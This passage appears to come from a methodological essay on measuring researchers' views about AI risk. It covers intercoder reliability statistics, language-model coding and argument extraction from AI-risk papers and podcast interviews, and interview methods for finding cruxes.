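Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the coders would have reached by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

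If each coder had picked 10 texts at random, both would have marked a given text with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would have left it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the sleeping coder gets, means no more agreement than expected by chance.

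Kappa depends heavily on how common the view is. If each coder had marked 50 texts instead of 10 and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.8. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky unless the codes are about equally common in both.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all coders' labels pooled together. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, the choice between alpha and kappa hardly matters. In Benoit's example of ten articles on which two coders agree 60% of the time, kappa is 0.091 and alpha is 0.095.

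Alpha is the better choice when there are more than two coders, when some coders skipped some texts, or when the labels form a scale. Suppose coders rate how likely an author thinks a catastrophe is, from 1 for very unlikely to 5 for very likely. Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. Alpha can count the second as much worse. (A weighted version of kappa can do this too, but only for two coders at a time.)

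### What errors do to the totals

According to Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, coders usually revise their categories until they agree on perhaps 70 or 80% of documents, and researchers then ignore the remaining disagreement. Grimmer and colleagues argue that ignoring it is safe only when agreement is near-perfect.

If two coders agree on 70% of documents, their average accuracy can be at most 85%. They reach that maximum if both are right whenever they agree and one is right whenever they disagree. Agreement doesn't set a corresponding minimum, because the coders could be making the same mistakes.

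Even good coders can get the totals wrong. In an example from Grimmer and colleagues, 70% of documents belong in the first of two categories. One coder classifies 80% of documents correctly and puts 62% in that category, while the other classifies 90% correctly and puts 66% there. The average is 64%. Both coders underestimate the larger category because it has more documents to misclassify. Grimmer and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single number. Here the range is about 70 to 76% if the two coders are as accurate as their agreement allows, which Grimmer and colleagues admit is optimistic.

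The same arithmetic makes rare views look more common than they are. Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers hold some view, and a coder correctly classifies 95% of those who hold it and 95% of those who don't, which most projects would consider very good. On average, the coder will correctly count 9.5 of the 10 and wrongly add 4.5 of the other 90, for a total of 14, which is 40% too many.

Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, point out that nearly every manifesto in the large-scale manifesto project was coded only once, by one coder. They asked trained coders to recode sample manifestos and compared the results with the project's own "gold standard" answers. They call the misclassification "serious and systemic" and recommend a much simpler set of categories.

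The project's best-known product is a left-right score, which subtracts the percentage of left-wing statements in a manifesto from the percentage of right-wing ones and can in theory range from −100 to 100. For one test text, Benoit reports that the official score was 25.2 but the test coders' median was 5.96. Random mistakes would tend to push scores towards the middle like this, because a right-wing manifesto has many right-wing statements to misclassify and few left-wing ones. Careless coding of alignment researchers' writing could similarly make both the most and the least worried look more moderate, shrinking the measured gap between them.

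One remedy is to use more coders. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) paid large numbers of non-experts to code political texts and got results comparable to those of experts. This would probably not work as well for a blog post about mesa-optimisation, because a reader who does not know the jargon may not even notice that the author has made a prediction.

### A language model and two authors

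*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to code writing about AI risk. They studied how two groups of researchers deal with each other: those in AI safety, who work on problems such as alignment and loss of control, and those in AI ethics, who work on problems such as discrimination and accountability. They collected 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete output of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled the other 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers to an earlier collection.

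They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. Counting 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high gives four modes of engagement. (Nineteen papers dropped out because the full text wasn't online.)

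| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that it had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Kappa for their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they thought the reasons justified it. Afterwards, kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

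The second pair of figures doesn't measure independent agreement, because the authors reconsidered a score only when it differed from the model's, and they did so after reading an argument for the model's score. Kappa would almost certainly have risen even if the model had been wrong in many of these cases, as long as its reasons sounded plausible. The increase measures how often the authors accepted those reasons.

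Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are open about the procedure and report both pairs of figures. But their discussion of limitations gives only the second pair and describes the check as "independent human verification". On the scale they cite, from Landis and Koch (1977), the second pair counts as "substantial" agreement. The first pair, which is the independent one, counts as "moderate" for engagement and only "fair" for integration.

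The revised scores may still be better than the original ones. A model that has gone through all forty pages can point to a paragraph that a tired human missed. That is a good reason to use the revised scores in the analysis, but anyone who wants to know how well people and the model agree after all this learning needs new papers. Dönmez and Falenska did this with their students. Between the first fifty abstracts and the second fifty, average kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on whether a paper was about alignment, and from 0.57 to 0.73 on whether it had a social aspect. The second batch may have been a little easier, but nobody had seen the others' labels for it. (The averages hide some variation: on the social question, one pair of students reached 0.92 in the second round and another only 0.59. The students' agreement on the "underspecified" label is unknown, since the figures cover only the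 two yes-or-no questions.)

Almost two-thirds of the 272 papers in the check came from the rare modes, which make up less than 5% of the whole collection. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, the figures in the table don't carry over to the full set.

The check was also much better at finding false alarms than misses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at every paper that the model had put in a rare mode, but at only 100 of the roughly 3,360 it had called disengaged. Even if all 100 had been correct, the true error rate in that group could easily have been as high as 3%, which would mean about 100 more papers in the rare modes, compared with the 163 they found. The broad result would still hold, since over nine-tenths of papers would count as disengaged. The comparisons between fields are less reliable. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational,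 but this is based on only about 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers.

### Does "disengagement" mean refusal?

Even if the scores were perfectly reliable, it would be unclear what the 95.4% means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields, and as something researchers often do in the name of neutrality. Under their instructions to the model, however, a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field, and the lowest integration score if it stays within its own field's framing. Two low scores put it in the disengaged group, whatever the reason.

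A paper may be coded as disengaged for many reasons. The safety collection includes work on noisy training labels and on robots that explore unfamiliar surroundings, and such papers may have had no occasion to discuss AI ethics. Some authors didn't know the other field's work, and others had little room to discuss it in eight pages. Some did refuse to engage, as the definition says, but we can't distinguish them from the rest by their scores. They seem unlikely to be the majority, because 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field at all, which works out at about seven in ten of the disengaged papers.

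The problem of silence recurs here because the scheme has no code for papers that had no reason to raise the subject. All such papers end up in a category whose name and definition suggest an attitude. Two coders would easily and correctly agree that a paper on label noise never mentions AI ethics, but they could still be quite wrong about its author's attitude to the subject.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh elsewhere describe disengagement more mildly, as each field pursuing its own agenda, and they warn that their methods can't fully capture an author's intentions. The number supports this milder description, since very few papers in either field discuss the other in any depth, but it isn't evidence that safety and ethics researchers refuse to talk to each other. A more careful scheme could split the group into papers that never mention the other field, papers that mention it in passing, and papers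 that explicitly set the dispute aside. Only the last would be evidence of refusal, and an analyst could test even that by writing to some of the authors.

Another way to test a code is to compare it with a different code for the same papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record whether each of the 163 papers in the rare modes endorses, qualifies, contests or only describes particular risks and remedies. "Contests" was meant for papers that call a risk overstated or a remedy harmful. Only 17 of the 1,254 labels (1.36%) were "contests". The first model had classed 32 of these papers as radical confrontations, so at least 15 of those have no "contests" label. The first model may have classed too many papers as confrontations, or the second may have overused "qualifies", which made up 26% of its labels. It is unclear which, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had no time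 to check the second model's labels against a person's. The labels for the risks each paper addresses are also unchecked, since one author assigned them alone, once with the categories of the paper's own field and once with those of both fields combined.

### Letting a computer find the categories

All of these problems start with categories that somebody chose. An alternative is to have a computer find them. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment papers and forum posts and used an algorithm to group them by similarity, without specifying the groups in advance. They found several subfields growing side by side, at a time when newcomers had few other overviews of the field. The approach needs no codebook or coders, and it gives the same result every time if the settings stay the same.

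But similar texts needn't express similar views. Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* uses much the same vocabulary as the original, so an algorithm that compares words would probably group the two together, even though Christiano wrote his to disagree. Writing style also affects how similar texts look. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ran this kind of analysis and found that safety and ethics papers became more alike over the years. They suggest that the fields may be converging, or that researchers in both may be using the same AI tools to write. They used the automatic groups to help draw up their categories, but judged the groups too coarse for anything more detailed without further reading.

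Dönmez and Falenska ran both methods on the same 281 papers, so their results show where the two differ. The algorithm sorted the abstracts into ten clusters by their characteristic words. Many clusters matched the students' labels fairly well. Others reflected a technique instead of an aim, such as a cluster of 39 papers about learning from human feedback, which researchers use to make models safer, more polite or better at following instructions. The algorithm also had to assign every paper to the cluster that fitted best, including the 69 whose aim the students could not determine.

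## Extracting arguments with language models

A code such as "expects deception" records that a researcher holds a view, but not why. One researcher may expect models to deceive because she thinks training rewards it, and another because he has seen a model deceive in a test. To compare their reasons, an analyst has to record which claims each researcher uses to support which others.

For *Structure of Decision* (1976), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues read archival records, including those of a British government committee that discussed Persia in 1918, and drew cognitive maps by hand of what the speakers thought caused what. Each point on a map is something that can rise or fall, and each arrow is a claim that one thing affects another. An arrow gets a plus if the two move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs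 along a path gives the sign of the indirect effect.

Vera, the invented researcher, suspects there will be a serious accident because AI companies will race and racing companies cut back on testing. On her map, a minus arrow runs from racing to testing and another from testing to accidents. Together, the two minus arrows imply that more racing leads to more accidents. But Vera never said that testing prevents accidents. A coder who drew only what she stated would have to leave out the second arrow, and nothing would connect racing to accidents.

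Making such maps takes a lot of skilled reading, so a study can cover only a few speakers. The maps also can't easily represent definitions, such as what counts as a lie. Koçak and colleagues add that critics have faulted the maps for leaving out the feelings that commit people to a position.

Koçak and colleagues used language models instead of human readers. They applied their method, PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs), to Lex Fridman's podcast, in which he interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, usually for two or three hours. Their paper first appeared in November 2025, and the 2026 version differs considerably.

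### From an interview to a conflict

At most stages, two models do the same task separately, and a third compares their answers and writes the final one. In the November 2025 version the two workers were DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 made the final decision. The models go through these steps:

1. They summarise what each guest said about AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation and everything unrelated.
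2. From each summary they extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one. They label every premise as factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative, and as explicit or implicit. A conclusion with its premises is called a reasoning chain.
3. They sort the conclusions by topic and mark each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
4. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different guest, and ask whether one person could hold both.
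5. If not, they look for claims in the two chains that can't both be true, and give each conflict one of the five types.
6. They separate root conflicts from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were settled.

For example, the investor Marc Andreessen thinks it wildly improbable that AI will destroy humanity, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a misaligned AI could plausibly do it. The models classed this conflict as derivative of a causal conflict over whether the story of an AI escaping human control makes sense at all.

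None of this requires the guests to take part or even to have met. On existential risk, the 2026 version compares 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, in 9,182 pairs. The models judged 82.0% of these pairs incompatible, but only 36.9% of the pairs on jobs and 25.7% of those on human relationships. On those last two topics, then, most pairs of guests who sound opposed could both be right.

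### What guests leave unsaid

The 2026 version contains 1,943 conclusions, and 76% of them rest on at least one implicit premise. The models marked only 4.9% of forecasts and 9.1% of factual premises as implicit, compared with 32.3% of causal premises, 39.7% of definitional ones and 42.5% of evaluative ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that guests leave out definitions and values because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that these are obvious or widely shared.

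These percentages also depend on how many unstated premises the models add. In the November 2025 version, 95.8% of chains had an implicit premise, and more than 90% of the moral premises were implicit. One chain for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had 31 premises, including "Humanity being destroyed is bad", which he hadn't said but the models added with a confidence score of 100. In the 2026 version, the chain for a similar conclusion of his has eight premises, only one of them implicit. Both chains come from the same interview, so the difference arose because the models stopped adding premises that nobody would dispute.

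That seems an improvement for most purposes, since premises that people might reject are hard to spot in a list of truisms. But it means that the finding that 42.5% of evaluative premises are implicit depends on the instructions and models that produced the chains, as well as on what the podcast guests said.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The paper's main example compares Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when Fridman interviewed them both in 2024. In the 2026 version, LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and that people can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. One of his three routes to this conclusion has four premises:

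- Anyone's AI that tries to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart.
- The assistant will block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
- Throughout history, new technologies have led to countermeasures.
- Breakthroughs in AI spread through the industry so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine and to complex software that never has a bug. He adds that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance. He also argues that formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what it should) can never provide certainty.

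The models labelled the comparison with a perpetual motion machine as definitional and the one with bug-free software as causal. Yet both comparisons describe what permanent safety amounts to without making a causal claim, so the second label is questionable. A questionable label matters more here than it would in an essay about Yampolskiy, because the paper's main results are counts of such labels.

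According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about forecasts and causes. The first root conflict in the comparison is about a forecast. LeCun expects gradual progress, while Yampolskiy assumes that systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves.

By the paper's own test, the two premises as worded don't conflict, because both can be true. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says of human-level AI: "It's not going to be an event. It's going to be gradual progress." In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy allows that "we may succeed and do good job with GPT-5, six, seven", then says that the systems just keep improving, without saying how fast. If an AI system got slightly better every year for thirty years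 and started rewriting its own code in the last year, both men would have been right.

The premise in the chain doesn't state Yampolskiy's fear of a sudden jump, which might otherwise support the result. Later in the interview, he imagines a nine-month training run in which a system becomes superintelligent after two months, so it is already dangerous when its developers begin to test it. Fridman replies that progress should be incremental enough for people to see the danger coming, and LeCun would presumably agree with him. So there is a real conflict over whether a dangerous ability can appear between one round of tests and the next. But a reader who measured whether AI improves gradually wouldn't settle that conflict, because Yampolskiy had already half granted that it does.

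The paper also lists a conflict over whether people can recover from failures, and this one easily passes the test. Yampolskiy says that with existential risk "you only get one chance". LeCun calls it "ridiculous" to think that getting the safeguards slightly wrong would kill everyone. He expects engineers to correct their mistakes as they did with jet engines, which took decades to become reliable. He therefore doesn't think anyone needs a guarantee of safety, which also explains why he can concede much of what Yampolskiy says. Yampolskiy concludes that no guarantee is possible, and LeCun himself told Fridman that designing safeguards wasn't a problem with a mathematical proof of safety at the end of it.

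In the interviews, Yampolskiy and LeCun have another disagreement that may matter more than the one about the speed of progress. Yampolskiy says that developers no longer design AI systems but grow them, like a plant, and find out afterwards what they can do. LeCun agrees that large language models are not controllable. He is optimistic about a different kind of system, which would choose its answers by optimising an objective with safeguards built in. If the most capable systems remained language models, he would seem to lose one of his reasons for confidence, though not the others.

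For the same reason, a root conflict isn't necessarily a crux. LeCun's chain has three separate routes to its conclusion, so someone could refute a premise on one route and still leave him with two. The notation can make this hard to see because, in the November 2025 version, a plus sign between two premises can mean either that the conclusion needs both or that one is enough. Readers have to infer which from context.

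That version also produced a different root disagreement for the same two interviews. It contrasted LeCun's claim that people can control AI through design with Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible, and classified the conflict as factual. The two claims are incompatible, but they come close to repeating the men's conclusions, and most readers would already have known that LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about control.

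The models also found conflicts between compatible views in other comparisons. The economist Paul Krugman told Fridman that he didn't see robots taking all our jobs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that software can replace routine office work, and that job losses would be modest for five years and then increase rapidly. The models found two root conflicts here, one about a forecast and one about a fact. But the two views conflict only if we ignore the word "all" in Krugman's claim. Someone could easily believe that software can do routine office work, that many clerks will lose their jobs in the 2030s, and that robots are not taking all the jobs.

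### Counting the conflicts

LeCun and Yampolskiy supply one of the 7,526 pairs on existential risk that the models judged incompatible. On average, 40.1% of the root conflicts in these pairs were causal, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were factual, 11.1% were evaluative and 4.0% were definitional. These figures exclude a few pairs for which the models gave no usable result. Guests often cited facts, which made up 38.6% of the premises in the chains, but contradicted one another about them much less. Forecasts made up only 10.7% of the premises. Koçak and colleagues point out that an adversarial collaboration, which took months of work with experts, also traced disagreement about AI risk mainly to causes and forecasts.

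The pairs aren't independent, because each optimistic argument appears in dozens of them. If the models misread a guest's conclusion, the mistake affects every pair that includes it. The 2026 version therefore resamples whole conclusions instead of pairs, and the share of forecasts and causal claims remains large. This accounts for chance in which conclusions were sampled, but not for a model's tendency to call a certain kind of claim causal, which would recur in every resample.

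The percentages also describe a podcast's guests, only a few of whom are alignment researchers. On existential risk, the pair of Alex Garland, who directed *Ex Machina*, and the television host Tucker Carlson counts as much as the pair of LeCun and Yampolskiy. One pessimistic argument in the paper, made by four guests, is that robots will turn on their makers, "following the Skynet/Terminator or Frankenstein pattern". Most alignment researchers would reject that argument, or at least resent the comparison.

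The comparisons also aren't limited to one period. The interviews in the first version run from 2018 to April 2025, so the models may pair a remark from before ChatGPT's release with one from after it. By the paper's estimate, the odds that a guest's conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after the release. Two people paired from either side of it may disagree partly because the earlier speaker had seen less of AI's development.

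### Checking the chains

The two worker models were fairly consistent in classifying a conflict once they had found it, but less consistent in finding it. For existential risk, both found the same conflict in 74.2% of cases and placed it in exactly the same premises in 59.9%. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 84.6% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, but not much. Kappa would be about 0.79 if both models assigned the five types in the same proportions as in the final results.

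Koçak and colleagues note that the gap between 74.2% and 59.9% comes from differences over where in a chain to place a conflict rather than over which conflicts exist. This is a fair defence when the goal is an overall count, but a weaker one when an analyst wants to tell a subject which of their premises someone else rejects.

To check whether the chains were accurate, two students compared the summaries for thirty guests with the 200 chains that the models had extracted from them. Neither student found any invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of the chains. This is good evidence that the chains follow the summaries. But models had written the summaries too, the students didn't compare the chains with what the guests had said, and nobody asked the guests whether the chains were accurate.

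In November 2025, the models extracted 109 chains from the same thirty summaries. They later extracted nearly twice as many. Both numbers could be right, since a long argument can be recorded as one chain with many premises or as several chains with a few each, and a student could rightly accept either version. But the choice affects the totals, because a guest whose views on extinction are recorded as four conclusions appears in four times as many pairs as a guest whose views are recorded as one.

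A check against the summaries also can't catch a mistake that is already in them. Fridman suggested to LeCun that people would have no "significant incentive" to build a desire to dominate into AI systems. LeCun answered: "Well, there's all kinds of incentive to make AI systems submissive to humans." The 2026 version includes the "significant incentive" clause in one of LeCun's premises, although the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript attributes those words to Fridman. LeCun didn't object to them and may well agree, but the two claims are different. A general might want an AI that obeys him and dominates everyone else, which is consistent with LeCun's claim but not with Fridman's.

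Interviewers often restate their guests' views, and guests often don't correct slightly wrong versions. The transcript shows who said what, but the models that extract the chains receive only a summary of the guest's views, in which a suggestion from Fridman looks the same as a claim from LeCun.

Even the transcripts have errors. For 383 of the 463 episodes in the first version, Koçak and colleagues used transcription software with a reported accuracy of 98%, which would leave about one word in fifty wrong. The podcast's own transcripts also contain mistakes. In LeCun's, he describes the fear that cleverer species end up "distinguishing" the others, where he presumably said "extinguishing". A language model will probably infer the right word there, but it would have no sign that a "not" was missing.

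Research suggests that language models tend to drop limits and hedges when they summarise scientific writing. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when asked to be accurate. Three of them, including a DeepSeek model, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Machine summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations.

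Those models are old now, and current ones may do better. Interviews also differ from research papers, which usually state the limits of their findings explicitly. A guest may hedge with "I think", a laugh or a long pause. It is unclear whether this makes the problem worse, because an interview has fewer explicit limits for a summary to omit. But this kind of error does the most harm to a reconstruction. If a summary changes "this could happen with systems trained in this way" to "this will happen", it gives the guest a forecast they didn't make, which can then conflict with someone else's.

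An analyst can test for this with fairly little work, since thirty guests would be enough. One group of readers would list the guests' hedged claims from the summaries, and another would list them from the full transcripts. Comparing the lists would show how much the summaries had lost.

### Two accounts of the dispute over jobs

The November 2025 version of the paper describes the guests' dispute about jobs as mainly causal, while the 2026 version describes it as mainly about forecasts.

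| | November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions about jobs | 30 | 120 |
| Optimistic and pessimistic | 7 and 6 | 66 and 36 |
| Pairs compared | 42 | 2,358 |
| Pairs judged to disagree | 39 | 869 |
| Topics per conclusion | One | One to three |
| Root conflicts per pair | One | One or more |
| Causal share of root conflicts | 59.0% | 37.8% |
| Evaluative share of root conflicts | 0% | 6.7% |

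In 2026, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots. Events, such as a shift in debate from how automation works to how soon it would come, are unlikely to explain this, because the two versions cover mostly the same interviews. The 2026 version includes a few newer ones, such as those with Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis, who run Google and Google DeepMind, but these could hardly have raised the number of conclusions about jobs from 30 to 120.

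Several parts of the method changed between 2025 and 2026, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which change mattered most. In 2026 the models divided the summaries into more conclusions and could assign each to as many as three topics, so many remarks partly about jobs now counted under that topic. They could also name several root conflicts for a pair instead of only one. In 2025 the models set aside pairs whose conclusions were compatible, but still classified 93% of the pairs on jobs as disagreements. In 2026 the test was whether one person could hold both conclusions, and the models classified only 37% as disagreements. Applying the old rules to the new chains would help separate the effects of these changes.

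The first result also rested on only 13 conclusions, seven optimistic and six pessimistic, so a single pessimistic conclusion could appear in seven of the 39 disagreements (18%). Analysts should prefer the 2026 result, which is much better supported. Forecasts are 28.8 percentage points more common among the roots than among the premises, and the lower bound of the 95% interval is 18.4 points. Causal claims are also more common among the roots, but only by 8.7 points, with a lower bound barely above zero.

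The distinction between "causal" and "forecast" claims is less clear in this debate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fridman that AI would make society and individuals much richer, which the models labelled a forecast. The investor Ray Dalio said that automation produces wealth gaps. The models labelled that claim causal, and classed its conflict with Altman's as causal too. But Altman's claim is also about what AI will cause, and Dalio's has obvious implications for the future. Almost any prediction about AI and jobs could get either label, so the change between the versions may be partly a change in labelling.

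The label affects the advice, because Koçak and colleagues recommend evidence and tests for causal disputes but say that time will partly settle forecasts. A government might have paid for studies of how automation affects wages after reading the first version, but decided to wait after reading the second. Both versions still support the broader claim that guests disagree much more about what AI will do to jobs than about whether the effects would be good.

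### Are values missing?

Koçak and colleagues argue that their method finds values where they matter, even though speakers leave values unstated more often than anything else. In the debate about human relationships, 29.6% of root conflicts are evaluative, compared with 11.1% in the debate about existential risk. Two of the four root conflicts between Altman and Dalio are evaluative, and the paper presents this as a sign that the method doesn't force every dispute into the usual pattern. A value that both sides share also can't be what divides them, even if they rarely mention it. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both think that extinction would be terrible.

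This is a good answer to the claim that the method can't detect values at all, but it doesn't show that 11.1% is the right figure. In November 2025, the evaluative share for existential risk was 1.2%, while the causal, forecast and factual shares were within four points of the later ones. The definitional share fell from 17.3% to 4.0%. The results on causes and forecasts therefore look fairly reliable, unlike those on values and definitions.

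The models also compare one conclusion at a time, so they can miss a value that a guest expressed elsewhere in the interview. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman says that society should weigh the benefits of AI against the risks, as it did with cars. Yampolskiy replies that this would mean experimenting on eight billion people who haven't consented and couldn't give informed consent, because they don't understand what they would be agreeing to. Someone who thought the risk was small could still make this moral objection. Consent doesn't appear in any of the eight premises of the chain that the paper compares with LeCun's. LeCun calls the concentration of power in a few companies a much bigger danger than everything else. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable can still disagree about how much risk of it is worth taking to avoid some other harm.

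Some of the conflicts that do count as evaluative aren't about values in the ordinary sense. In a few cases the models gave a type outside the five, such as "epistemic", and Koçak and colleagues reclassified the conflict by hand. They labelled one dispute "evaluative" although it was about whether probability estimates of catastrophe are valid, which few people would call a moral question. In the comparison between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, the models classified a root disagreement about whether arguments for existential risk are testable as factual, though Koçak and colleagues write that the two men partly disagree about what counts as evidence. None of the five types fits such disputes, which are common among alignment researchers.

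In the debate about relationships, where values are supposed to matter most, evaluative premises make up 25.7% of the chains and 29.6% of the roots. The difference is only about four points, with an interval from roughly −9 to +17. Guests talk about values more on this topic, but it isn't clear that they clash over values more than would be expected from how often they mention them.

As an example, the paper compares Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda told Fridman that 80% of conversations with the companion made users feel better immediately. Huberman, in another interview, said that AI personas were filling up dating platforms and that he preferred real human contact. Koçak and colleagues write that Huberman "does not contest" Kuyda's measurements and disputes only whether such results count as the good she is measuring.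 But none of the three premises in his chain refers to loneliness or her product. He may accept her figures, doubt them or never have heard of them, and finding out would require asking him.

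## Interviewing researchers to find their cruxes

Interviewers can ask what people mean by a word, which of their reasons matters most to them, and what would change their minds, all of which essays often leave out. An interviewer could also have asked Andrew Huberman whether he believed Eugenia Kuyda's figures, and he could have answered in one sentence. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) used interviews because many ideas about AI risk exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies.

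Even one conversation can correct a label that seems accurate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes Paul Christiano as the leading gradualist, someone who expects AI's effects to grow smoothly rather than in a sudden jump. Alexander realised only when he talked to Christiano that the label was relative, and that Christiano still gave a sudden jump about a one-in-three chance.

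### Finding a double crux

A crux belongs to one person. When two people disagree about a claim A, a double crux is another claim, B, that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. CFAR teaches a procedure for finding one:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Define the terms and pick a specific case, preferably a decision about what to do.
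3. List your own cruxes separately, then compare the lists. You can also search together by saying what would make you stop believing A.
4. Imagine that you have learned the truth about B, and check whether you would really change your mind about A.
5. Repeat with a new claim if necessary.

The fourth step is easy to skip, but apparent cruxes often fail it. Suppose Ana thinks governments should require a licence to train the largest AI models, and Ben thinks they shouldn't. They argue about whether today's models deliberately deceive their testers. Ana is sure they do and Ben is sure they don't, so this looks like a double crux.

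An interviewer then asks Ana to suppose a careful study has found no deliberate deception. She would still want licences, because she thinks later models might deceive people and governments would need years to set up licensing. The interviewer asks Ben to suppose the study has found plenty of deception. He would still oppose licences, because he thinks today's models are too weak to do much harm and governments could introduce licences within months if that changed.

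So the study would change neither conclusion. But the two answers suggest a better candidate for the crux, which is how quickly governments could set up licensing. Ana would wait if it took months, and Ben would want to start now if it took years. Neither had mentioned this during the hour. An analyst with only a transcript of the argument would probably have reported a factual dispute about deception.

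Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, describes a method in which two people try to accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the "if". Sabien admits that they may check the crux they agreed on and find that one of them hasn't changed their mind about their original disagreement, and notes that the method "has yet to receive formal study". When someone names a crux in an interview, they are predicting their own reaction, and they can be wrong. An analyst should therefore write "she says that this would change her mind", at least until it has.

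CFAR designed the procedure for people who want to learn from each other, and not every interview subject does. Sabien observes that someone who wants to win might hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points. When a partner is wary, CFAR advises going first by laying out your own beliefs and showing how they could be proved wrong. That probably works well between colleagues, but if an interviewer does it, the subject may repeat the interviewer's reasons instead of giving their own.

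### Asking experts what they think for themselves

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had a standard list of questions but could rephrase them and follow up on the answers. McLean asked:

- what the first human-level AI would look like, and when it would arrive
- whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how, and with what probability
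- what the AI safety community would have done in a world where its efforts had prevented such a catastrophe
- which research direction would reduce the risk most, and whether it could backfire
- what mistakes the community had made.

Seven participants expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four leaned towards expecting something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. McLean had expected less opposition to the field's standard views. There was no consensus on the community's mistakes.

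These numbers are minimums. Not every topic came up in every interview, so McLean warns that if seven people held a view, the other ten didn't necessarily reject it. The seven who expected something like a language model are also a mixed group. Two of them thought people should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because researchers can study existing models but not systems that nobody has invented. Someone could hold that view about what to work on and still think human-level AI will probably be something else, so readers who see only the count could mistake a research strategy for a forecast.

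The participants' objections are at least as useful as the counts. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Participants often called this a bad definition and answered a question they liked better. The interviews let them explain what was wrong with it, for example that AI improves at different rates on different tasks, whereas a questionnaire would have made them accept the definition or leave a blank. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks that the length of a task largely determines how hard it is for AI, predicted that a system able to work alone for a month would already have published theoretical physics papers. This tells an analyst more about his view than a date would. The disadvantage, which McLean acknowledges, is that participants were often answering subtly different questions.

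McLean also asked participants to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others, which AI safety researchers call giving an inside view. Without this request, seventeen similar answers might show only that seventeen people trust the same two colleagues. But people may not act on their inside view. A researcher might put the risk of catastrophe at 40% by her own reasoning and at 15% after accounting for disagreement from people she respects. She could honestly give either number, so an analyst should ask for both and label them.

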